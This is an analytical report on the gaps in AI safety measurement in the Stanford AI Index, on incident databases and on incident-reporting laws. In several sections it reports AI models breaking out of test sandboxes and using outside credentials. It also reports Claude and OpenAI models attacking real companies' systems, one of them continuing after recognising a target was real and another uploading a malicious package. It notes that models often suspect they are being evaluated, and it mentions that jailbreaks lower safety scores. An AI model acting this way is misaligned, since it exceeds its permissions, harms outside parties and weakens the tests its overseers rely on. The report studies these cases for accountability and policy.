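| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 63 | 36 | 5 |

Developers reported about seven times as many capability results as responsible AI results. Stanford HAI says that almost all of them report capability benchmarks, which is a slight overstatement, since three of the seven models have three results or fewer.

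A company with an empty cell may still have tested its models for safety. Stanford HAI notes that the companies run internal evaluations and hire people to try to make their models misbehave, but rarely publish results on shared benchmarks. At least seven of the nine responsible AI tests date from 2024 or earlier, so a company that replaced an old test with a harder one of its own would also get an empty cell for the old test.

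Stanford researchers also test models themselves, and their HELM Safety score averages five benchmarks, which cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Stanford HAI thinks the tests may no longer be sensitive enough to distinguish the leading models. An average can also hide a serious weakness. If the five tests count equally, a model with perfect scores on four and 0.75 on the fifth gets 0.95, the same as a model that scores 0.95 on all five.

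Scores vary more on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent" on how well they resist requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation. In ordinary use, most models got "Good" or "Very Good". When a second test added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, nearly every model's score fell, some by a full grade or more.

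The jailbreak result is probably the most useful safety figure in the chapter, because someone who wants to misuse a model is likely to try a jailbreak. But the test is still in beta, so MLCommons identifies the models only by number, and a legislator cannot find out which company's model was weakest. The grades published with model names are for models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nearly two years old when the AI Index came out in April 2026.

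The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. That year IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Part of the fall came from including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Without them the average would be about 46. Some of the questions also changed, so it is hard to say how much less open the remaining companies became.

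This index measures disclosure, which is useful for safety but isn't the same thing. A company that published alarming test results in full would score better than one that published nothing.

### Eight numbers that would say more

Several organisations now produce figures that bear more directly on whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous and whether safeguards are keeping up. The AI Index contains at best a partial version of each.

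#### How models behave

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its developer can count how often it takes something it has no permission to use. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

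The closest measure in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, is τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of a shop or an airline while following company policy. The leading models pass between 63% and 70% of the time. But the pass rate doesn't separate innocent mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, from policy violations, such as giving a forbidden refund.

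Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The AI Index's chapters on technical performance and responsible AI have no figure of this kind.

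#### What models can do

The AI Index does report one dangerous capability, but it presents the result mainly as progress. Cybench contains 40 professional-level cybersecurity tasks, such as breaking encryption or exploiting a flaw in a website. The best agents solved 15% of them without guidance in 2024 and 93% by early 2026. Stanford HAI calls this the steepest improvement among its agent benchmarks and suggests that such tasks suit current agents well. The improvement is also a safety concern, because these skills help attackers as well as defenders. The responsible AI chapter lists Cybench as a security benchmark but records only whether companies report it, and the scores appear in another chapter.

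The AI Index has less on biological weapons. Its list of responsible AI benchmarks includes WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The chapter shows which companies publish their WMDP results but gives no scores.

The length of tasks a model can finish alone is another useful measure, because an agent that works for hours without supervision has more opportunity to do damage. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Globaia, a group that publishes visual data about global change, the best models had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cybench records how long its tasks took human competitors, from two minutes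 to almost 25 hours, but Stanford HAI doesn't use those times to show how model abilities grow.

The share of AI research done by AI systems is important because automating research could speed up every other trend. Only the companies could calculate this share. Outsiders can test how good models are at research, and Stanford HAI reports that agents' success on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, rose from about 17% in 2024 to 64.4% in early 2026. Real research is much harder. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither test shows how much of a company's research its models do.

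#### What companies and governments do

A survey that the AI Index ran with McKinsey found that 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in annual revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. Most of these organisations use AI but don't develop leading models, so the survey cannot show how much Anthropic, Google or OpenAI spends on safety, or how many people work on it there.

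The chapter's highlights state that "AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025", which is easy to misread. The survey asked which part of the organisation was mainly responsible for governing AI, and the share that named a dedicated AI governance role rose three percentage points, from 14% to 17%. That increase doesn't show how many people were hired.

Many AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The Transparency Index partly covers this by scoring what companies disclose about their models' risks, and the average company earned about 32% of the available points. But a detailed framework can still set its limits too high to prevent anything, so someone would have to read the frameworks to judge them.

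Stanford HAI's map of government testing institutes shows fully operational ones in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, with more planned elsewhere. It does not give their staff or budgets, so an office with ten people would look the same as one with two hundred. The map was also partly out of date when it appeared. It shows South Korea's institute as still in development, although the institute opened in November 2024, and Stanford HAI uses a name for the American institute that the US government dropped in June 2025.

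The table below shows whether three of the main AI indicator products cover each of the eight measures. "Partial" means a product has a figure for part of the subject. The AI Index column covers the chapters on technical performance and responsible AI, where these measures would belong. The Vibrancy Tool column uses the 42 indicators in the tool's 2024 version. The OECD column is based on the OECD index's stated focus on national policies and institutions.

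| Measure | AI Index 2026 | Global AI Vibrancy Tool | OECD.AI Index | An available number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions in agent tests | Absent | Absent | Absent | 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| How often models suspect a test | Absent | Absent | Absent | 96% of cases, early Mythos 5.2 (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Dangerous cyber and biological capability | Partial: cyber only | Absent | Absent | 93% of Cybench tasks |
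| Length of tasks that models complete alone | Absent | Absent | Absent | About 17 hours (METR) |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | No share; 15% of a human method's gain on one research task (Epoch AI) |
| Safety staff or spending | Partial: mostly companies that use AI | Absent | Absent | 41% of the largest companies expected to spend $25 million or more (McKinsey) |
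| Quality of company safety frameworks | Partial: disclosure only | Absent | Absent | No grade; 32% of points for disclosing risks (Transparency Index) |
| Capacity of government testing institutes | Partial: a map | Absent | At most partial | No capacity figure; five fully operational institutes (Stanford HAI) |

The AI Index does not fully cover any of the eight. The Vibrancy Tool's responsible AI pillar consists only of counts of responsible AI papers at each of six conferences. Those counts can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with the safety of a country's models. By Stanford HAI's count, the American total across the six conferences fell from 788 papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812.

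### Why the numbers are missing

Part of the reason is that the companies' results aren't comparable. Anthropic built its own scenarios, and OpenAI uses simulated workplace tasks, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Suppose an agent steals credentials in 30% of the scenarios where it cannot finish the job honestly, and never in any others. A company that includes 10 such scenarios in a set of 100 will report a rate of 3%, while a company that includes 50 will report 15% for the same agent.

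This is a strong argument against ranking companies, but a weaker one against showing how one company's models change over time. Anthropic's fall from 39% to 3.1% is informative even without comparable results from OpenAI, provided the scenarios stayed the same. The AI Index could print a separate series for each company, as it already does for revenue.

Companies also choose what to disclose. OECD's *Definition of AI Incidents*, an entry in its policy database, mentions a G7 reporting framework that is meant to make developers' risk measures easier to compare, but taking part is voluntary. Self-driving car operators in California, by contrast, have to report quarterly figures to the state's Public Utilities Commission, so Stanford HAI can report that Waymo provided about 283,880 paid trips a week there by late 2025. Stanford HAI can also use crash reports to discuss how safe the cars are,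 but it has no equivalent data for chatbots and agents.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so disclosure is becoming less voluntary, at least for those documents. But the frameworks are plans, and the law doesn't require companies to report scores on a common test.

Secrecy explains only some of the missing measures, because outsiders can test any model that is on sale. Artificial Analysis asked 26 models 6,000 factual questions, and the AI Index published the results, with "hallucination rates" from 22% to 94%. The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, not the share of all its answers that were false. Somebody with enough money and access could also run the same agent scenarios on every leading model and publish the results. But only the companies can supply some other numbers,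 such as their safety budgets or the share of their research done by AI.

A simpler explanation is enough for the Vibrancy Tool and the OECD.AI Index, which score countries, whereas most of the eight measures describe an AI system or a company. Fattorini and colleagues require an indicator to cover many countries over several years, and they dropped business use of AI from the Vibrancy Tool because the surveys covered too few countries. Only a handful of countries make leading models. The tool also fills gaps with the median, so if only three countries had a figure for unauthorised actions, the other 33 would all receive the middle one, even countries such as Estonia that had never built the models being measured.

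The staff and budgets of testing institutes would still suit the OECD's Index well, because governments decide them.

None of this justifies the gap in the AI Index, which devotes a long chapter to individual models. Its yearly schedule is a better reason to leave out safety results, but a note that newer models may have surpassed them would solve that problem. The AI Index already prints such a note with its Arena ratings and benchmark records, which go out of date just as fast. Without the note, a reader of an annual report might not know that Mythos 5's rate of 39% had become a poor guide to Anthropic's newest model within months.

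Saturation has a similar weakness as an explanation. The leading models now score much the same on HELM Safety, but they also do on many capability tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the top 15 models all score above 87%, and on a benchmark of tax questions they are within about three percentage points of each other. Stanford HAI published those results anyway. The missing measures, such as the jailbreak scores of named models, are also not saturated, since models can still differ widely on them.

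A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a better reason for caution. A model is unlikely to fix fewer bugs because it thinks it is being tested, but it could plausibly behave better. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A low rate of unauthorised actions could therefore mean that a model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test. Printing the rate of these suspicions beside the behaviour rate would help readers judge how much weight to give a good result.

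The way Stanford HAI compiles the AI Index probably explains the missing safety measures as much as any of these difficulties does. None of the report's seven data suppliers specialises in safety. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known public testing platforms, including Artificial Analysis, Arena and Epoch AI's benchmarking site, mostly measure reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. To report unauthorised actions, its own team would have to take results from separate company documents and decide which were comparable.

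### Should immature numbers stay out?

Stanford HAI may be right to wait, because readers repeat its figures without the caveats, as they did with the 88% for organisational adoption and the 23-fold American lead in private investment. A headline that "AI agents break the rules 3% of the time" would be more misleading, because the 3.1% describes one model in scenarios that its developer designed. It could reassure a minister about untested agents in hospitals or banks. METR's 17-hour figure is also above the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

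Publishing such numbers could also penalize companies that disclose their results. If the AI Index had shown 39% for Mythos 5 and a blank for a competitor that published nothing, many readers would have concluded that Anthropic's model was the dangerous one. Companies would then have a reason to publish less or to design easier scenarios, and by Goodhart's law the measure would become less reliable just as it was starting to be useful.

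These are good reasons to publish safety numbers carefully, but Stanford HAI doesn't hold its capability numbers to the same standard. It reports a study that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%. It also bases its headline about the United States and China on Arena's votes, despite its own warnings about them. If a report publishes unreliable capability numbers with warnings but leaves out unreliable safety numbers, readers will see far more evidence that AI is improving than evidence about whether it is safe.

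The Transparency Index already partly remedies the penalty for honesty by giving a company no points for information it doesn't disclose. A table that showed "not published" next to a company's name, in the same type size as a competitor's 39%, would also help readers notice missing results. Stanford HAI's table of empty cells is a start, but it records only whether a company published a result, not the result itself.

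For METR's measure, "more than 16 hours" would be accurate, and a legislator would still learn from it that models can do work that takes a person about two days. I would leave out anything that looks like an overall safety score, because nobody yet knows how to weigh a model's behaviour against its abilities.

### Fairness, privacy and work

Some critics would list different missing measures. They argue that AI already harms people through biased decisions, misuse of personal data and bad working conditions, and that a list dominated by agents and weapons directs attention to harms that mostly have not happened yet. For example, Nicol Turner Lee described to Congress a child welfare tool that disproportionately flagged Black families, and none of the eight measures above would cover it.

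The AI Index gives this view considerable support. Stanford HAI says the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. The AI Index's main evidence for comparing countries on fairness is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which relied on one researcher in each of 138 countries. The researchers answered its questions between November 2023 and February 2024, so their answers were more than two years old when the AI Index printed them. The United States and Canada scored highest for action against bias, but the American answers date from before the Trump administration replaced Biden's AI policy.

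The country scores also describe laws, government programmes and the work of campaign groups, so they cannot show how many people an algorithm wrongly refused a loan or a job. The scores have the same problem with privacy, because a country can have a strong data protection law that companies often break.

Companies appear to be paying less attention to fairness as well. In the McKinsey survey, the share that considered it a relevant risk fell from 34% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the share actively addressing it fell from 29% to 22%. Only 16% considered the displacement of workers relevant, which isn't surprising, since it mostly harms the workers. Stanford HAI covers employment in its economy chapter but has much less on workplace surveillance, hours or pay, which are among the subjects of the scorecard that Karamanli's report proposed to the OECD.

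Some existing measures show large harms that the usual benchmarks miss. On a Slovenian test of common sense, Llama 3.3 answered 87% of questions correctly in the standard language and 53.6% in the Cerkno dialect. Each question has two possible answers, so its dialect score was little better than guessing. Another study, of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts shared online by users of the companion chatbot Replika, identified six kinds of harm, including harassment and encouragement of self-harm. Stanford HAI notes that most safety frameworks don't cover harm that develops through a relationship with a chatbot.

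Whether this is the larger omission depends partly on what one counts. It is larger by the number of people already affected, but the case for the eight measures rests on how severe the harm could become and how quickly the systems are changing. The AI Index already has eight pages on fairness and language and five on security and safety. Few of the fairness pages measure harm, though, and many list benchmarks for particular languages or map the strength of countries' policies.

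The gaps in measuring fairness and agents have different causes. Fairness is hard to reduce to one number because its meaning depends on the setting. Stanford HAI points out that a measure that works for a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Employers, banks and hospitals would each have to supply their own figures, and many of them have no obligation to publish anything. For agents, several organisations already have numbers, and the main job is to run the same tests on every company's models.

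An index that added only one group of measures could encourage companies to improve one kind of safety at the expense of another. Stanford HAI describes a study in which several institutions trained a shared model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Adding random noise during training strengthened privacy protection, which an index that measured only privacy would count as an improvement, but it reduced the model's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. The hospitals with the least data were affected most, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%.

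## What do counts of AI incidents show?

The AI Index's most easily quoted safety figure is its count of AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI reports 362 for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The counts come from the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. Stanford HAI also includes a chart from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Most of the difference between the two databases' figures comes from how they find and count incidents, so a legislator who saw only the 2025 total and the January 2026 figure could wrongly conclude that incidents had surged within weeks.

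### Editors and software

Anyone can send a news article or public document to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) gives them five criteria: a specific event happened, the editor can identify an AI system, the system helped cause the event, someone was harmed or nearly harmed, and the evidence is good enough. To judge whether the system helped cause the event, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

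Under the rules, small differences can decide how an event is classified. If a lawyer files a brief with court cases that an AI tool invented, that is an incident, but it usually isn't one if a colleague catches the mistake in a draft. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, whereas a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people isn't counted unless it has serious consequences. Editors record what their sources allege without investigating each claim themselves.

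The OECD's monitor uses software for the same work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model removes AI events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest. The software then classifies the individual articles and gives each event the label that most of its articles received, so an event with three articles is classified as a hazard if two of them describe a hazard.

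The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

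A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. For example, the monitor classified Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Claude Mythos model as a hazard, based partly on an Arabic-language article (OECD's *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026)). Stanford HAI's chart excludes hazards, while the AI Incident Database includes near harm in its total. The OECD's figure is larger even though its definition is stricter on this point.

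Both databases miss harm that nobody reports publicly. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and conspicuous cases. The OECD's software reads many languages, which helps with the language bias but hardly with the bias towards conspicuous cases. A deepfake of a film star will probably make the news in any country, but a benefits office that wrongly refuses a few hundred people may not, and those people may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

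### Three reasons for a rising count

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many people use AI, how often it harms them and how much of that harm gets into the database:

recorded incidents = users × harmful events per user × share of harmful events recorded

Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 180 the next. These invented figures show three ways this could happen:

| | Users, millions | Harmful events per million users | Harmful events | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
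|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 4 | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Second year, AI does more harm | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 25% | 180 |
| Second year, more people use safer AI | 200 | 3 | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Second year, better reporting | 100 | 4 | 400 | 45% | 180 |

In the third row, recorded incidents rise by 80%, while recorded incidents per million users fall from 1 to 0.9. The true risk to each user falls by a quarter, which would be good news for someone deciding whether to use AI. But the total number of harmful events still rises by half, so hospitals, courts and police would have more victims to deal with.

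Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend heavily on journalists. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, both counts will rise even if AI causes no more harm than before.

Changes in method can also affect the trend. The OECD replaced its classification software in November 2024 and is still reprocessing older events. The latest edition of Atherton and McGregor's guide, from October 2026, lets editors record a large campaign and one of its component events as separate incidents, which could raise future totals. Stanford HAI prefers the AI Incident Database for its stable records, but the database's editors also keep adding incidents from earlier years.

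Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, meaning how much people use the technology. Aviation measures exposure in passenger miles, and the AI Incident Database reports that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI has no agreed equivalent. A count of users would treat someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as someone who leaves an agent working overnight with access to a company's servers.

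### The survey that stayed at 8%

The survey that the AI Index ran with McKinsey measures the share of responding organisations that reported an AI incident, and it doesn't depend on news coverage. That share was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. If incidents at companies had grown as fast as the AI Incident Database's total, one might expect the share to have risen.

Stanford HAI nevertheless concludes that incidents increased, because the affected organisations reported more of them. The share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%. Taking the middle of each band, and assuming an average of 12 incidents in the top one, gives about 4.3 incidents per affected organisation in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025, practically no change. The groups are also small, since 8% of a survey of 1,000 organisations would be only 80.

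The survey does support a different worry. Among affected organisations, the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

The survey's 8% figure could have stayed flat while harm rose elsewhere. Stanford HAI describes fraudsters who used deepfake videos to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong and persuade fans, most of them older women, to send money. A survey of companies would miss those victims, and this one excluded China. Companies also can't report incidents they don't know about.

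### Claude's break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each case, testers told a Claude model to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. They also told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

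The consequences varied. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system.

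#### Four records or two

The AI Incident Database has four records for these four cases. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) covers Opus 4.7, and its editor's note explains that the first three cases are dated 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed them, because Anthropic did not say when each one happened. The database lists the fourth under September, although Anthropic places it in January. A chart of incidents by month would therefore show when the public found out, and a December break-in disclosed the following spring could be counted in the wrong year.

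The OECD's software put the first three cases into one entry on 30 July (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026)). It then created another entry for the same three cases on 1 September (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)), a day after Anthropic published an update on its security measures. This can happen because, under the OECD's methods, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event. Two entries from August also combine Anthropic's break-ins with those of OpenAI and Meta. Keyword searches found no separate entry for the fourth case, though there may be one.

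The monitor thus undercounted by merging three break-ins and overcounted by entering them again. It also labelled them inconsistently, listing harm to rights and reputation in the July entry but harm to property and reputation in the September entry. The September entry gives the AI system's task as detecting anomalies, although the models were carrying out the attacks.

#### What a total leaves out

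In both databases, a small mistake and a serious attack each count as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page lists an example of each from 2025. In one, lawyers defending Anthropic in a copyright case submitted testimony whose citations had wrong titles and authors generated by Claude. In the other, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. A thousand incidents like the first would add far more to a yearly total than one like the second.

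Totals also can't show how well anyone understands an incident. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it was most concerned about Mythos 5. The count is the same under either explanation, but the first calls mainly for better test environments and the second for better models.

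Nobody knows how many similar cases remain undisclosed. Two of the first three companies whose systems Claude entered had not noticed before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Before then, either of those two companies would have answered "no" to a survey question about AI incidents. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that OpenAI kept quiet about another case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki, until Reuters made it public.

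Anthropic published something close to a rate. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and six of them, about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and newer models did so about 30% of the time. The low rate in the original runs is probably due more to how rarely Claude faced such a situation than to how carefully it behaved.

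### What mandatory reporting will add

New laws in California, New York and the European Union require some companies to report incidents to the government, so officials should learn of cases that never reach the news.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery | A yearly summary without company names |
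| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Annual reports from a new state office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | Usually 15 days | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The models' developers | Without undue delay | No duty to publish the reports |

SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make a model work) or from a developer losing control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also qualify, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed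 to provoke it.

The four break-ins Anthropic disclosed probably fall outside this definition. Anthropic reported no injuries, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. California could therefore report zero critical incidents for a year in which the AI Incident Database recorded these four. Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, and SB 53 might not have required disclosure.

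New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will get information to officials sooner, but early reports tend to be incomplete. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July. Three days later, it was just beginning to notify the companies and had not found the fourth case. More than six weeks after that, it changed its explanation of the cause. The state's count will be more useful if officials ask for updates and correct their records. The Paypers reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which gives companies a reason to report, but perhaps also a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly.

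The EU's rules are much broader. They define a "serious incident" to include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and education, so incident reports could reveal the everyday harm that newspapers miss. But a supplier can report that an algorithm unfairly rejected an applicant only if the rejection leaves some trace the supplier can find. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which could delay the reports.

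Once the new reports arrive, published counts may rise simply because companies must now report incidents they could previously keep private. The OECD plans to accept direct submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. This would improve coverage but again make new counts hard to compare with earlier ones.

None of these laws requires companies to report how much people use their systems along with the incidents, so no one can calculate an incident rate from the reports alone. The EU comes closest, because suppliers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, and officials could divide incidents by registered systems. But a hiring tool that sorts a million applications would count the same as one that sorts fifty. For AI agents, a rule like California's trip reporting for robotaxis could require each company to report the hours its agents worked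 and the kinds of systems those agents could access.

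## Can reports built around safety fill the gap?

Incident databases record harm after it has happened. Other publications try to judge how dangerous AI models are becoming, or how well companies and governments are preparing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers government tests of models, and the *International AI Safety Report* reviews the research. The AGILE Index and the second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* compare countries. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe the latter's methods in *Global Index on Responsible AI*.

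| Report, latest edition covered here | What it assesses | Evidence | Form of the result | Who pays or hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Nine AI companies | Company documents and a survey of the companies | Letter grades | A non-profit that lives on donations |
| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | More than 30 models | The institute's own tests | A trend for each ability | The British government |
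| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | General-purpose AI as a whole | Published research | Written findings | The British government, which provides the secretariat |
| AGILE Index, 2025 | 40 countries | Policies, research output, records of AI risks | Scores from 43 indicators | Chinese research institutes, including one in the state's academy of sciences |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | 135 countries and jurisdictions | Documents that local researchers collect | Scores from 38 indicators | Canada's government helped to fund the first edition |

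### Grades for companies

The AI Safety Index comes closest to filling the gap in the AI Index because it assesses the quality of individual companies' safety work. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six domains on the American scale, from F (0) to A (4.0).

| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
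| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The headline that nobody beat a C+ depends on how the index converts scores to grades. A company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's value, so Anthropic missed a B-, worth 2.7, by 0.04. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and got the same C as Google DeepMind. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+. The finding about existential safety, the domain on preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity, is much more robust, since six companies failed and the best got a D+.

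The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A count of published safety frameworks would miss this, because a company that loosens its framework still has one. Detecting the change requires comparing the old text with the new.

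The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. More than a quarter of the indicators are about information sharing, and outside reviewers can only credit testing or governance they can find out about. The institute tries to remedy this by sending the companies a survey. In the previous edition, which covered eight companies, five answered for the first time. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called this a win for transparency. The responses do improve transparency, but they are still the companies' own descriptions of themselves.

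Even outsiders with much better access than the safety index's panel can't publish much of the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions had affected the evidence for them.

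The grades also reflect judgement. No test shows whether a company's plan for controlling very capable AI deserves a D or a D+, so the grade depends on what the reviewers think an adequate plan would contain. The institute publishes its indicators and grading method, so critics can see what the panel considered, but another panel could reasonably grade the same evidence differently. The institute is also a campaigning group that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Using an independent panel is a fair answer to the suspicion that the institute decides the grades, but the institute still chooses the domains, and a group more worried about biased hiring tools would choose different ones.

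No government appears to have based a rule on these grades. They would be a poor basis for one, because a company could challenge any penalty by arguing that another expert would have given it a higher grade.

### Tests by a government

The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models over about two years when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. Models completed about 10% of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. The institute also had experts try to get around models' safeguards, and they succeeded with every system they tested, but the effort required was growing. Finding a general method of extracting dangerous biological information took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

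The AI Index lacks figures like this last one. It measures a safeguard in hours of expert effort, which a legislator can understand without knowing about benchmarks. However, the report did not name the two models, so nobody could use the figure to ask the company with the weaker safeguard what it intended to do.

The institute has good reasons to leave out names. Companies give it access voluntarily, sometimes before release, and might stop if the results were used to rank them. A public list of the weakest safeguards would also help people who want to misuse a model. But the institute has since published some results about named models, including its finding that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be in a test. It can therefore decide case by case whether to name a model. For instance, it could do so once the developer has had time to fix the weakness,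 as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

### A review of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report summarises what research does and does not establish about general-purpose AI. It gives no score and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers. The 2026 edition warned that tests before release were becoming a less reliable guide to how models behave afterwards, partly because models more often distinguish testing from real use.

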